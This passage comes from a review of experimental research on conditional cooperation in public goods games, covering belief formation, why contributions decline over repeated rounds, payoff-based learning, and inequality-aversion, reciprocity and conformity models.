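Unconditional contributions did rise with group size. Since conditional cooperators' tables barely changed, Li and Noussair infer that these students expect more of others in larger groups, but they didn't ask the students what they expected. They also point out that each contribution had a greater total value in a larger group, just as cleaning a park benefits more people when the park has more visitors. The results might be different for a cash gift to a charity, because its total value doesn't grow when the charity must divide it among more recipients.

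This experiment tested only responses to the average, since the students' tables didn't show individual contributions. The students responded to an average in much the same way whether it described one person or seven, but the experiment can't show whether they would have cared how many of the seven had contributed.

### Waiting for others in real time

People who fill in a contribution table are asked to make their gifts depend on what others give, and some may do so because they think it is expected. Levati and Zultan (2009), in *Cycles of conditional cooperation in a real-time voluntary contribution mechanism*, tried to avoid this by letting people watch one another. Groups of four played four rounds of three minutes each. Two members had 15 tokens per round and two had 5, and the marginal return was 0.5. Players clicked a button to add one token at a time and could not take any back.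 In 18 groups, players saw the others' contributions as they happened, while in another 18 they saw them only when the round ended.

The researchers counted how many other players contributed between one of a player's contributions and her next. They called this count, plus one for the player herself, the cycle length. If she adds a token, another player adds two, a third adds one, and then she adds another, the cycle length is 3 because two others contributed in between. Someone who ignores the others might click several times in a row, which gives cycles of length 1. Someone who waits for all three others has cycles of length 4.

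With live information, the players with 5 tokens waited for 1.31 others on average before contributing again, compared with 0.59 when they couldn't see what others were doing. For the players with 15 tokens, the figures were 0.89 and 0.52. These numbers are hard to interpret because a player can't wait for someone who has stopped contributing. Levati and Zultan therefore kept the amounts each group contributed and had a computer shuffle the order of the tokens 30,000 times. In the groups with live information, the players with 5 tokens waited for more people than in any of the shuffled versions, and those with 15 waited for more than in all but 53 of them.

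Not all players waited. If the order had been random, about 5% of the observations would have fallen among the longest 5% of cycles, but the actual share was 21% for the richer players and 28% for the poorer ones. However, 17% of the richer players' observations and 19% of the poorer players' fell among the shortest 5%, so some players contributed in quick bursts even when they could see the others' contributions. Players contributed a total of 24.9 of a possible 40 tokens per round with live information and 19.8 without it, and most of the difference came from the richer players.

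Cycle length is only indirect evidence that people respond to the number of contributors, even though it counts people and ignores how much each of them gives. A player who waits until two others have clicked has also seen the pool grow by at least two tokens, and she may be responding to that instead. Waiting can also be a tactic. The same four people stayed together for all four rounds, so a player could hold back a token to put pressure on the others. The experiment is good evidence that people adjust to one another without a form that prompts them to, but weaker evidence of why they do it.

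### Deciding in sequence

Players can also take turns and see some of the earlier choices. In Anwar and Georgalos (2023), *Position Uncertainty in a Sequential Public Goods Game*, students at Lancaster University played in groups of four. Each student had 10 tokens and could contribute all or none. The marginal return was 0.75. In one version with 32 students, the third and fourth players knew how many of the two players just before them had contributed, but not whether they were third or fourth. Each stated in advance what she would do in every case.

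In *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Anwar, Georgalos and SenGupta (2025) used the same arrangement with 85 students in groups of five. Each student chose once whether to cooperate, and the choice applied to a separate prisoner's dilemma with each of the other four. The table compares the two experiments. The figures for the prisoner's dilemma cover players who didn't know their position.

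| Of the two previous players | Contributed in the public goods game | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Neither cooperated | 27.5% | 41.2% |
| One cooperated | 77.5% | 37.0% |
| Both cooperated | 82.1% | 37.6% |

The 77.5% also includes second players whose only predecessor had contributed. One table in the 2025 paper gives 44.1% instead of 37.6%, which conflicts with the paper's text and with its own overall average.

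In the public goods game, one contributor raised others' giving a lot, and a second added very little. Every gift was 10 tokens, so the number of contributors and the average contribution rose together, and the result doesn't show which one players responded to. The rules may also have exaggerated the first contributor's effect. A player who wanted to match an average of 5 tokens had to give either 0 or 10, and many may have chosen 10.

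Some contributions in this game could be selfish. Anwar and Georgalos designed it to test a theory by Gallice and Monzón, in which players contribute to keep later players contributing. Suppose a player sees that the two players before her contributed, but doesn't know whether she is third or fourth. She believes that everyone else will contribute until they see somebody keep their tokens. If she contributes, all four do and she earns 30. If she keeps her tokens, she earns 25 as the third player or 32.5 as the fourth. That averages 28.75, so she does better by contributing.

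In theory, a selfish player should keep her tokens when only one of her two predecessors has contributed, because she can't restore the chain of contributions. Most players contributed anyway. The middle row is therefore better evidence of conditional cooperation than the last row, where selfish players and conditional cooperators would make the same choice. Anwar and Georgalos estimate that about 18% of the players in this version followed the selfish theory, 44% contributed if at least one predecessor had, and 32% always contributed.

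In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, cooperation did not rise with the number of cooperators, and the small differences between the rows were not significant. Anwar and colleagues classify 48% of their subjects as free riders. Asking people to decide in advance doesn't seem to explain the result, because cooperation was about as common when the same students later made one choice at a time after seeing what their predecessors had done.

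The payoffs may explain part of the difference. In the linear public goods game, a contribution costs the same whatever the others do. In this prisoner's dilemma, defecting earned an extra 100 points against a cooperator and 50 against a defector, so a player who cooperated gave up 200 points if all four others defected and 400 if they all cooperated. This larger sacrifice when more people cooperated could cancel out a player's wish to return their cooperation. But the experiments also differed in group size and wording. Students in the public goods game put tokens into a "common project", while those in the prisoner's dilemma chose between options labelled X and Y, which may have made it less obvious that anyone was contributing.

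## Beliefs about others, and why contributions fall over repeated rounds

In most public goods games the players choose at the same time, so a conditional cooperator acts on what she expects the others to give. If the game has several rounds, she can revise that expectation each time she sees what they gave. Contributions usually fall from round to round, and economists disagree about why. Conditional cooperators may be giving less because the others gave less than expected, or people may be learning that they earn more by keeping their tokens.

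### Whether beliefs cause contributions

People who expect others to give more usually give more themselves, as Croson's students did. This could reflect conditional cooperation or false consensus, the tendency to believe that others behave as we do.

Players' guesses about others can match their own contributions even when the guesses don't influence what they give. Suppose one player decides to give 16 tokens and another 4, both for reasons unrelated to the rest of the group. When the experimenter asks what the others will give, each uses her own choice as a guide and answers 16 or 4. A researcher who compared the guesses with the contributions would find a slope of 1, as if both players were matching what they expected, but neither would change her contribution if she learned that her guess was wrong. Paying for accurate guesses doesn't solve the problem, because someone who knows nothing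 about the others may do well to assume that they resemble her. The same doubt applies outside the laboratory, for example to the finding that Zurich students who expected many of their fellow students to donate were more likely to donate themselves.

To show that beliefs about others affect contributions, a researcher has to change those beliefs for reasons unrelated to the person who holds them. Bechtel and Scheve (2017), in *Who Cooperates?*, did this in representative surveys of 8,500 people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents played a public goods game, and an experiment varied how much cooperation different respondents expected from others. Those with higher expectations contributed significantly more. False consensus can't explain this difference, because the experiment determined who expected more, regardless of respondents' own generosity.

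With a sample this large, even a small effect would be statistically significant, so the result is better evidence that expectations matter than that they matter a lot. Almost half of the respondents were conditional cooperators, and they were on average richer, younger and more educated than the rest. Experiments with students may therefore overstate how common conditional cooperation is, although the 68% share in the representative Danish sample is evidence against this.

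### Predicting contributions from tables and guesses

If people act on their beliefs, their contributions should be predictable from what they expect others to give and how they respond to what others give. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, measured both for 140 students in Zurich. Each student filled in the standard contribution table once and played ten ordinary rounds in groups of four that changed at random after every round. In each round, students also guessed the average contribution of the other three members, and earned a small bonus for accurate guesses. Half of the sessions began with the table and half with the ten rounds.

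A student who guesses 8 and has entered 5 in her table's row for 8 should contribute 5, but students followed these predictions only loosely. If the tables fully determined contributions, students would contribute one more token for each extra token predicted. They contributed an estimated 0.24 more, or 0.44 without the 10% of students whose tables fitted no type. Even among students with the same predicted contribution, those who guessed one token higher gave about 0.67 tokens more, or 0.55 without the unclassified students.

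Students therefore tended to give an amount between their table entry and an exact match. For example, a student who expects 10 tokens from the others and whose table entry for that amount is 4 would give about 7.2 tokens in the first five rounds and 6.1 in the last five, according to the estimates that exclude unclassified students. Some free riders also gave more than their tables indicated, since 23% of the students entered zero in every row but only 14% gave nothing in all ten rounds.

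Fischbacher and Gächter suggest that some students gave extra early on to raise everyone's expectations, even though their groups kept changing. False consensus could produce the same result. If a student decides, for whatever reason, to give more than she entered in her table, she may guess that others will give more too. In that case, the estimated effect of guesses on contributions is too large.

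The guesses themselves followed a simple rule from one round to the next:

new belief = 0.118 + 0.415 × others' average in the last round + 0.569 × own last belief

A student who expected 10 tokens and saw the others give 4 would expect about 7.5 in the next round. The constant is not significantly different from zero and the two weights add up to almost 1, so the new belief is roughly an average of what she expected and what she saw, weighted somewhat toward what she expected. The rule was much the same in the first five rounds and the last five.

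### How partial matching lowers contributions

A conditional cooperator who gives a little less than she expects from others can start a long decline. Suppose a group of four has one free rider and three members who each contribute 80% of the average they expect from the others. These three expect an average of 10 in the first round, and in each later round they expect the average the others gave in the previous round.

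In the first round, each of the three conditional cooperators gives 8. Each then sees the others give 8, 8 and 0, an average of 5.33, and so gives 0.8 × 5.33 = 4.27 in the second round and 2.28 in the third. If a fourth conditional cooperator replaces the free rider, contributions fall by only 20% a round. The table shows what each conditional cooperator gives in these two groups, and in two groups whose conditional cooperators match the others' average exactly.

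| Group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four who match exactly | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Three who match exactly, one free rider | 10 | 6.67 | 4.44 | 0.26 |
| Four who give 0.8 of what they expect | 8 | 6.40 | 5.12 | 1.07 |
| Three who give 0.8 of what they expect, one free rider | 8 | 4.27 | 2.28 | 0.03 |

Either a free rider or partial matching is enough to bring contributions down. The example exaggerates the speed of the decline because real people revise their beliefs more slowly. Under the rule that the Zurich students followed, four people who give 0.8 of what they expect would cut their contributions by about 10% a round instead of 20%.

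Fischbacher and Gächter used simulations to find out what was needed to produce the decline in their experiment, where the average contribution started at about 8 tokens and fell by 0.64 tokens a round. The simulated players started with the students' real first-round beliefs and contributions and met in the same groups. The researchers then varied how the players formed beliefs and how they responded to those beliefs.

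| How players respond to their beliefs | If they expect last round's average | If they follow the estimated belief rule |
|---|---|---|
| All match exactly | Stays at the starting level | Stays at about the starting level |
| Each follows her own table | Falls faster than in the experiment | Falls much as in the experiment |
| All follow the average table | Falls faster than in the experiment, then levels off | Falls much as in the experiment, then levels off |

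The first row shows that growing pessimism among the students can't alone explain the fall in contributions. Taken literally, the belief rule could lower contributions by at most 14% over nine rounds if everyone gave exactly what they expected from others, but actual contributions fell by roughly 70%. Most students gave less than they expected from others, which lowered contributions, and the lower contributions then lowered beliefs.

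The last row suggests that the decline doesn't depend on a mix of free riders and cooperators. In these simulations everyone followed the average table, giving 0.956 tokens plus 0.425 for each token that the others gave on average. That slope is low partly because the average includes the free riders' zeros. Without them it would be about 0.55, which is still far below 1, so contributions will fall in a group of people who all match partially, even if it has no free riders, though not to zero. Four people who follow the average table would settle at about 1.7 tokens each, whereas the students' contributions kept falling to the end, as did those in the simulations that used individual tables.

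The close fit is limited evidence, because the belief rule and the weight given to the tables came from the same ten rounds that the simulation reproduced. A successful prediction for a new group of students would be more convincing. The simulations show that partial matching could produce a decline of about the right size and speed, but something else could also produce it.

### Learning what pays

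A player who cares only about money but doesn't understand the game might contribute 12 tokens in one round and 6 in the next. If the others' contributions don't change, she earns 3.6 tokens more the second time. She may therefore contribute less again, without caring what anyone else gave. In this process, called payoff-based learning, people repeat choices that earned them more and drop those that earned less.

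The evidence from Zurich doesn't rule out learning as part of the explanation. Once the researchers accounted for the students' tables and guesses, contributions showed no separate downward trend, which seems to leave little for learning to explain. But a student who has learned to give less may assume that others are learning the same thing. Her guesses would then fall along with her contributions, and the researchers would attribute the decline to her beliefs.

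Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, tried to separate the explanations by controlling what players saw. They had 616 people in Lausanne, mostly students, play nine rounds in fixed groups of four, with a marginal return of 0.4. After each round, groups saw only the others' contributions, only their own earnings, both, or neither. Contributions should fall when people see what others gave if conditional cooperation causes the decline, and when people see what they earned if payoff-based learning causes it.

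| What players saw after each round | Groups | Fall per round, in percentage points | Groups with a significant decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 | about 1.0 | 24% |
| Others' contributions | 53 | 1.9 | 36% |
| Own earnings | 40 | 3.6 | 70% |
| Both | 40 | about 3.4 | 65% |

Contributions fell almost twice as fast when people saw their earnings as when they saw what others gave. Contributions ended higher than they started in 17% of the groups that saw only contributions, compared with 2% of the groups that saw only earnings.

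Players who saw only earnings could still work out what the others gave. A player who contributes 10 tokens and earns 21.2 can calculate that the other three contributed 18 in total. Conditional cooperators in these groups could therefore have been responding to the others' contributions. The results from the groups that saw both kinds of information are fairly good evidence against this explanation. Contributions in those groups fell about 1.5 points a round faster than in the groups that saw contributions alone, even though players could already calculate the earnings from the contributions. People who fully understood the game would have had little reason to react to the extra figure.

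The evidence that other people's contributions don't matter is much weaker. Burton-Chellew and Guérin call the effect of seeing contributions negligible because giving did not decline significantly faster in groups that saw them than in groups that saw nothing. But only 21 groups saw nothing, and the estimated decline was nearly twice as fast in groups that saw contributions, a difference of 0.9 points a round. The data are compatible with a difference as large as 2.2 points, which is more than the 1.7-point difference between groups that saw earnings and groups that saw contributions.

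In this experiment, the effect of seeing others' contributions on the decline depended on whether people already saw their earnings. Showing contributions to people who had seen nothing added 0.9 points to the fall per round, about a quarter of the total fall when people saw both. Showing them to people who already saw their earnings added nothing. About 1 point of the fall occurred even when people saw neither, so it can't have been a reaction to others' behavior or anyone's earnings. Some players may have thought the game through or reread the instructions, which were always available.

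Of the 568 players who described their own motives, 54% said they wanted to make as much money as possible, and 28% said they wanted to avoid unequal outcomes. These answers fit the learning view, but players gave them after nine rounds in which most groups had become less cooperative, so they may have described their motives at the end of the game more than those they started with. A selfish player who understood the game could also have contributed early on to keep her partners contributing, since the groups stayed together.

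Differences between experiments provide another test. Burton-Chellew and West (2021) analysed 237 public goods games, in which contributions fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points a round. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* summarises their finding that people learned to keep their money sooner when it was easier to discover that this earned them more.

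The marginal return affects how easily players discover this. At 0.4, a player who keeps 5 more tokens earns 3 more, and the others' total contribution would have to drop by 7.5 tokens to cancel the gain. At 0.8, she earns only 1 more, and a drop of 1.25 tokens cancels it. Large groups also make learning harder, because more people's choices affect each player's earnings. Still, *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* reports learning in groups of 12 and at a marginal return of 0.8, and also among people who played with computers that chose at random.

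However, conditional cooperation could also make contributions decline more slowly when the marginal return is high. Contributing then costs less, so people may match others more closely, as the two-person games of Baader and colleagues suggest. The pattern across the 237 games therefore supports payoff-based learning but does not rule out conditional cooperation.

The learning view has trouble explaining why contributions recovered after a restart in Andreoni (1988), and Fischbacher and Gächter treat the recovery as evidence against pure learning. Someone who has learned that contributing loses money should still know that when the experimenter announces a new game, but a conditional cooperator might well hope that others will start contributing again.

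### Whether experience changes the tables

Simulations based on contribution tables assume that people keep the same table throughout the game. Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020), in *The stability of conditional cooperation*, tested this by asking people for a new table every round. 134 people in Trento played ten rounds of a two-person game, each time with a random partner. Each player had 100 tokens and could send her partner none, 50 or all of them. The partner received three times the amount sent. One player moved first, and the other saw her choice before deciding. Before learning their role, all players stated what they would send as first mover and how they would respond to each of the three amounts.

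These responses make up a small contribution table, which lower expectations alone shouldn't change.

At the start, 67% of the players were conditional cooperators and 21.6% always sent nothing. Only 26% of all players kept the same strategy for ten rounds. Andreozzi and colleagues called a strategy stable if a player's first choice was also her most common choice in the last five rounds. 77% of those who began by sending nothing were stable, but only 30% of those who began by matching exactly were. Many conditional cooperators switched to always sending nothing, while hardly anyone did the reverse.

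Payoff-based learning would produce this pattern, but so could disappointment. After meeting several selfish partners, a player might no longer want to reward even a generous one. To test whether information about others mattered, the researchers showed some first movers their partner's full set of responses, which should have exposed selfish strategies that a single choice can hide. This had no significant effect on how many players remained conditional cooperators. The result is some evidence against disappointment, though all players could already see how their partners had treated them.

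Those who think people's tables stay stable with experience can cite the Zurich experiment, where students who filled in the table after ten rounds gave much the same answers as those who filled it in before. Eighteen students in the first group entered only zeros, compared with 14 in the second, a difference that chance could easily produce. Andreozzi and colleagues reply that each student filled in the table only once, and so had little opportunity to learn how to use it.

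They also point out that earlier studies found more stability in the overall mix of types than in individuals. Muller and colleagues found a fairly stable mix over five rounds, but almost two-thirds of participants changed type at least once. Volk and colleagues tested people three times over five months and also found a stable mix, though nearly half changed type at some point. The mix can stay the same if equal numbers of people switch in each direction. In Trento the switches didn't balance, so explaining the decline by fixed tables and falling beliefs alone would miss part of what happened.

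The Trento game differs from the standard one in ways that could matter. A player gets nothing back from the tokens she sends, whereas a contributor in the standard game recovers 0.4 of each token. Stating a full strategy ten times may also encourage people to experiment. The experiment shows that conditional strategies can erode within about an hour of play, but not how much of the usual decline comes from this.

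### High and low paths in Honduran villages

Average contributions can fall even while some groups keep cooperating. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* reports an experiment in which 2,591 adults from 134 Honduran villages played ten rounds in fixed groups of five. Each player had 12 lempiras per round, in an area where people typically earn about 50 a day. The researchers doubled the contributions and divided them equally among the group, which gives the usual marginal return of 0.4. Players knew that the others came from their village, but not who they were or how many rounds there would be.

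The average contribution fell from just over 7 lempiras to about 6, or roughly 1 percentage point a round, compared with more than 3 points in Zurich. Individuals' contributions also moved further apart. In the last round, 1,055 of the 1,527 people who began as high contributors were still high contributors, and 869 of the 1,064 who began as low contributors were still low. More than twice as many people moved down as moved up. The number who gave nothing rose from 165 to 224, while the number who gave everything hardly changed.

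The researchers interpret these results to mean that early cooperation sustains itself by encouraging more cooperation, while groups with too little of it get stuck at low contributions. They estimate that a village had an even chance of finishing with high contributions if about 60% of its players started by contributing more than 5.75 lempiras, and that this chance rose steeply as the share of such players increased.

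Lasting differences between people could explain much of this without any trap. A village with many generous people will start and finish high even if nobody influences anybody. Most of the otherwise unexplained variation was between individuals, and little was between villages. The 60% threshold is also hard to interpret as a tipping point, because each village had several groups and players responded only to their own group's results.

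The value of 5.75 lempiras raises a similar problem. People who gave less than this tended to give more in the next round, and those who gave more tended to give less. At a true tipping point, people would move away from the value on both sides. One would expect movement towards a middle value if contributions varied somewhat at random around each person's usual level.

The paper's estimates of how strongly people responded to their group disagree. In one analysis, the others' average contribution in the previous round had almost no effect on what a person gave. In another, people gave about 1 lempira more for each 1-lempira rise in that average. The second analysis isolates the effect by using the others' contributions from two rounds earlier, which works only if those contributions influence a person solely through the round in between. That is doubtful because the same five people play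 together throughout and may remember more than one round.

The paper recommends encouraging well-connected villagers to contribute early, so that others follow. People with more friends gave slightly more, about 0.03 lempiras for each additional friend. But the experiment did not test the proposal, because the players were anonymous and nobody could follow a well-connected neighbour's example.

### Sudden changes behind a gradual decline

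An average can also make behaviour look smoother than it is. If ten people each start by giving 20 tokens, and one more person stops contributing for good in each later round, the average falls steadily from 20 to 18 to 16 and so on, although nobody reduces her contribution gradually.

Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, looked for patterns of this kind in 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people. They grouped people whose contributions followed a similar course even if the main changes came in different rounds, so someone who stopped contributing in round 4 could be grouped with someone who stopped in round 8. They then used a statistical model that treats each decision as the result of a hidden intention to cooperate or to defect, and estimates how often a person switches between the two.

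Players in the ten-round games fell into six groups. One gave almost nothing throughout. Two kept contributing a lot, one of them even when the other players gave little. Another gradually reduced its contributions and mostly stopped contributing near the end. Another began close to the maximum and then dropped abruptly and permanently, in different rounds for different people. That last pattern resembles a conditional cooperator who runs out of patience, and is quite unlike the steady partial matching in the simulations from Zurich.

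The remaining group, whom Hausladen and colleagues call Switchers, moved back and forth between high and low contributions. They made up 21.4% of people across all the games and responded only weakly to what others gave. The researchers conclude that players should be patient with someone who suddenly stops contributing, because she may soon start again.

However, a person who chose at random would look much like the Switchers, who changed intention about half the time in the ten-round games. The evidence therefore doesn't show that they were following a strategy. The groups also fit the data loosely. They account for less than 30% of the variation in how people's contributions developed, and about a quarter of the participants resembled another group more than their own.

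Switchers were 41% of the players in seven-round games, 34% in ten-round games, 10% in twenty-round games and absent from thirty-round games. This could mean people experiment at first and settle down once they understand the game, which would support the learning view. But the games of different lengths came from different studies, with different participants and rules, and some of the twenty-round games included features such as punishment or chat. A cleaner test would randomly assign people to short and long versions of the same game.

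## Reciprocity, inequality aversion, conformity and norms as explanations

Suppose a player gives 12 tokens when the other three give an average of 15. She may dislike earning more than they do, or want to repay their generosity. She may want to do what other people do, or she may be following a rule she believes the others follow too. Her contribution table would look the same in all four cases. To tell the motives apart, researchers have to change something other than how much the others give, such as whether they chose their contributions.

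### Inequality aversion

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, express the dislike of earning more or less than others as a utility function for player i in a group of n people:

Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ × (1/(n − 1)) × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ × (1/(n − 1)) × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

Here xᵢ is the player's own earnings, and each sum runs over the other players j. The weight α measures how much she minds being behind, and β how much she minds being ahead. If α is 1 and β is 0.6, earning 24 while the others earn 30 is worth 24 − 6 = 18 to her, and earning 30 while they earn 24 is worth 30 − 3.6 = 26.4. Fehr and Schmidt assume that nobody minds being ahead more than being behind, so β is never larger than α. They also assume that β is below 1, since someone with a β of 1 would throw away a dollar to reduce her lead over another person.

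In the public goods game, the pool pays everyone the same amount, so two players' earnings differ by exactly as much as their contributions. Suppose the other three players each contribute g tokens, and she contributes x, which is no more than g. She is then ahead of each of them by g − x, and her utility is:

U = 20 − x + 0.4 × (x + 3g) − β × (g − x) = 20 + (1.2 − β) × g + (β − 0.6) × x

Each token she adds changes her utility by β − 0.6. If β is above 0.6, she adds tokens until she matches the others, then stops because another token would cost her 0.6 and also put her behind. If β is below 0.6, she gives nothing. In general, the threshold is 1 minus the marginal return, so at a marginal return of 0.75 she matches the others if β is above 0.25.

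The same person can be a free rider in one game and a conditional cooperator in another. Consistent with this, *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* reports prisoner's dilemma experiments in which more than 70% of people changed their strategy at least once across eight games with different payoffs. Someone who returned cooperation on principle, regardless of the payoffs, would not have changed strategy.

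The formula fits individual contribution tables less well. It predicts a slope of 1 or 0, but most conditional cooperators match others only partially. Fehr and Schmidt saw a similar problem in the dictator game, in which one person divides money with a passive recipient. Their formula predicts that people give half or nothing, but in one experiment about 60% gave something, but less than half. They suggest that people might mind each extra dollar of advantage more than the last.

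In the public goods game, this change would solve only part of the problem. A player would then accept a small lead over the others, say 6 tokens, and give just enough to keep it from growing. She would give nothing when they each give 5, 4 when they give 10, and 14 when they give 20, so her slope would be 1 once she started giving. But someone who gives 3 tokens when the others give 5 and 12 when they give 20 lets her lead grow from 2 to 8. To explain her behaviour, the theory needs a further assumption, for example that she judges her lead relative to the amount the others gave.

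An inequality-averse player might also give less than the average in case one of the others is a free rider, since every token she gives puts her further behind anyone who gave nothing. But the formula gives a free rider too much weight. If the others give 0, 20 and 20, her first token reduces her lead over two people and puts her behind the third. This is worth 2β/3 − α/3 to her, which is less than one third because β is below 1 and no larger than α. The token costs her 0.6, so she should give nothing, however much she dislikes inequality.

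The experiment in Groningen tests the formula directly. Contributing a token there cost 0.5, still more than one third. Yet when the others gave 0, 20 and 20, about two-thirds of the participants whose contributions varied at all gave something. This is strong evidence against the formula as a full account of conditional cooperation, but weaker evidence against inequality aversion in general, because people may compare themselves with the group's average rather than with each member, as Bolton and Ockenfels assume in a similar model.

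The sensitivity to free riders helps Fehr and Schmidt explain why contributions are so low at the end of repeated games. In the experiments they collected, 73% of 1,042 subjects gave nothing in the final round. Based on offers in bargaining experiments, they assume that 40% of people have a β of 0.6 and the rest a lower one. At a marginal return of 0.5, only the 40% would be willing to match others, and the chance that all four members of a random group are willing is 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%. Almost every group would therefore include someone who gives nothing, which is enough to stop the others from contributing. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that their model doesn't explain how contributions change before the final round.

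Random contributions help to distinguish inequality aversion from the other motives. If a computer randomly sets the other players' contributions, the amounts don't reflect those players' generosity, but they create the same differences in earnings as if the players had chosen them. An inequality-averse person should therefore respond equally strongly in both cases.

### Reciprocity

A reciprocal person responds to the intention behind a contribution. Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, measures kindness by comparing what someone gives another person with what she could have given:

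kindness = (payoff given − equitable payoff) ÷ (highest possible payoff − lowest possible payoff)

The equitable payoff is halfway between the most and the least she could give without wasting money. Each player then maximises:

U = own payoff + (the other's kindness, as she believes it to be) × (1 + own kindness)

Rabin applies this to a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators earn 4X each and two defectors earn X each. If only one cooperates, the defector earns 6X and the cooperator nothing. Suppose each player expects the other to cooperate and knows that the other expects the same. By cooperating, the second player gives the first 4X when he could have given her 0. The equitable payoff is 2X, so his kindness is 2X/4X, or one half. Her utility is 4X + 0.75 if she cooperates and 6X + 0.25 if she defects, so she cooperates as long as X is below 0.25. Above that, the extra money from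 defecting matters more to her than returning the kindness. If both players instead expect defection, each sees the other as hostile and both defect.

Rabin's next example forces the other player to cooperate. His kindness is now zero because he has no choice. She receives the same amount as before, but she has no reason to be grateful, so she defects.

Rabin's model covers only two players who choose at the same time. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (1998), in *A Theory of Sequential Reciprocity*, extend it to larger groups and to games in which people take turns. In their version, the kindness of an act also depends on what the person acting expects to happen next. In their prisoner's dilemma, if the first player cooperates, the second gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. A first player who expects the second to defect is therefore twice as kind as one who is sure the second will cooperate.

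With more than two players, a person's utility is:

U = own earnings + Y × Σ (own kindness to j × j's kindness, as she believes it to be)

Y measures how much a player cares about reciprocity. Kindness is the amount a player gives minus the midpoint of what she could have given. In the standard game, she can give each of the others between 0 and 8 tokens' worth of earnings through the pool. Contributing 10 tokens gives each of them 4, the midpoint, so it is neither kind nor unkind. If she expects the others to contribute g on average, contributing another token costs her 0.6 in earnings and adds 0.48 × Y × (g − 10) to her utility through reciprocity. With a Y of 0.25, she contributes nothing if she expects an average below 15 and everything if she expects an average above 15.

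The formula therefore predicts a sudden jump in contributions, which fits the partial matching in most tables no better than Fehr and Schmidt's formula does. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger chose this form for its simplicity and note that other forms would express the same idea. Partial matching is poor evidence for choosing between the two motives, since both would need more complicated formulas to explain it.

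People judge kindness by more than intentions. In *A theory of reciprocity*, Falk and Fischbacher (2006) asked 111 students in Zurich to imagine that someone had divided 10 francs with them, and to rate how kind this was from −100 to 100. The table shows how the average rating of the same offer depended on what else the person could have done.

| Offer to the student | Any division was possible | No other division was possible |
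|---|---|---|
| 8 francs | 62.0 | 41.1 |
| 2 francs | −71.9 | −31.5 |

Removing the choice brought the ratings closer to zero, especially for the unkind offer, but they remained well away from it. The ratings are opinions about imaginary offers, but people also act on such differences when money is at stake. In an earlier experiment by Falk and colleagues, people could reject an offer of 2 out of 10, which left both sides with nothing. They rejected it 44% of the time when the other person could have offered an equal split, and 27% of the time when the only alternative was to offer them 8.

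Falk and Fischbacher multiply the difference in earnings by an intention factor. The factor is 1 if the other person had a real alternative. Otherwise it is between 0 and 1, depending on how much the individual cares about outcomes alone. In that case, someone with a factor of 0 ignores contributions that nobody chose, while someone with a factor of 1 behaves as if she were purely inequality averse. Most people seem to fall in between, so they should respond to random contributions, but less than to chosen ones.

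This makes random contributions a less decisive test. If people ignore them, inequality aversion can't be the reason for their conditional cooperation. If people respond to them more weakly than to chosen contributions, intentions probably matter, but part of the remaining response could come from reciprocal people who also care about outcomes. Fehr and Schmidt add that the weights in their model could partly reflect judgements about intentions, because people often infer a bad intention from an unequal result. That would explain why people in an experiment by Blount accepted lower offers from a random device than from a person.

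### Conformity

A conformist does what others do because they do it, even if this doesn't affect anyone's earnings. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* distinguishes two reasons for conforming. People may want to follow a social norm or win approval, or they may treat others' choices as information about what is sensible.

*A Theory of Conformity* (Bernheim, 1994) models people who care what others think of their character, which others can judge only from their behaviour. If they care enough, people with different tastes settle on the same behaviour, because even a small departure would make them look like a worse type of person. Only those with extreme tastes behave differently. In a public goods game, this would draw contributions towards whatever amount the group treats as normal. But most of these experiments are anonymous, so a player gains no reputation by fitting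 in. The theory therefore applies less naturally to them than to a collection plate passed from hand to hand, unless players also care how they look to the experimenter or to themselves.

People can learn from what others do even when no one is watching them. A visitor to a museum with voluntary admission might look at the banknotes in the donation box to see what a reasonable person pays. A player who isn't sure how the game works might assume that the others understand it. If so, she should be influenced more by people who seem well informed, and stop following them once she understands the game herself. In charity experiments, people may also take others' gifts as a sign that the charity is good.

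The clearest test of conformity is whether people follow others whose choices don't affect their earnings. Thöni and Gächter (2014), in *Peer Effects and Social Preferences in Voluntary Cooperation*, tested this with groups of one employer and two workers. The employer paid both workers the same wage, and each worker chose an effort level from 1 to 20. Every extra unit of effort cost the worker 7 and benefited only the employer. Each worker then learned the other's choice and could revise their own. A random draw decided whose revision counted, and the other worker's original choice stayed in place, so neither could use a revision to influence the other.

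Workers changed their effort more often, and by more, than those in a control group who learned nothing about the other worker. Those who had worked harder than the other worker reduced their effort, but those who had done less barely raised theirs. Reciprocity models predict no change here, because the other worker has neither helped nor harmed the person responding. Most of the other models that Thöni and Gächter examined predict a change in the opposite direction. An altruist, for example, would do less for an employer whom someone else had already helped.

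The result is good evidence that people can respond to others without wanting to reward or punish them. But inequality aversion could also contribute, because a worker who makes more effort than the other earns less. Thöni and Gächter found that Fehr and Schmidt's model allows for some following of this kind, although such models exactly fitted only a minority of choices. The lopsided response is hard to explain with a simple theory of conformity, which predicts that a hard-working colleague will have as much influence as a lazy one. It may have arisen because some workers welcomed an excuse to do less.

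### Norms

A descriptive norm is what most people do, and an injunctive norm is what most people think one should do. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren drew this distinction in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (1990), which reported experiments on littering. The two kinds of norm can conflict, as when most drivers break a speed limit that most of them think people should obey.

Bicchieri combines both kinds in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). In her account, a social norm is a rule that people prefer to follow only if they expect enough others to follow it and believe that enough others think they should follow it too, and may penalize those who don't. People who follow a purely moral rule, such as Sugden's principle of unconditional commitment, comply regardless of what they expect from others.

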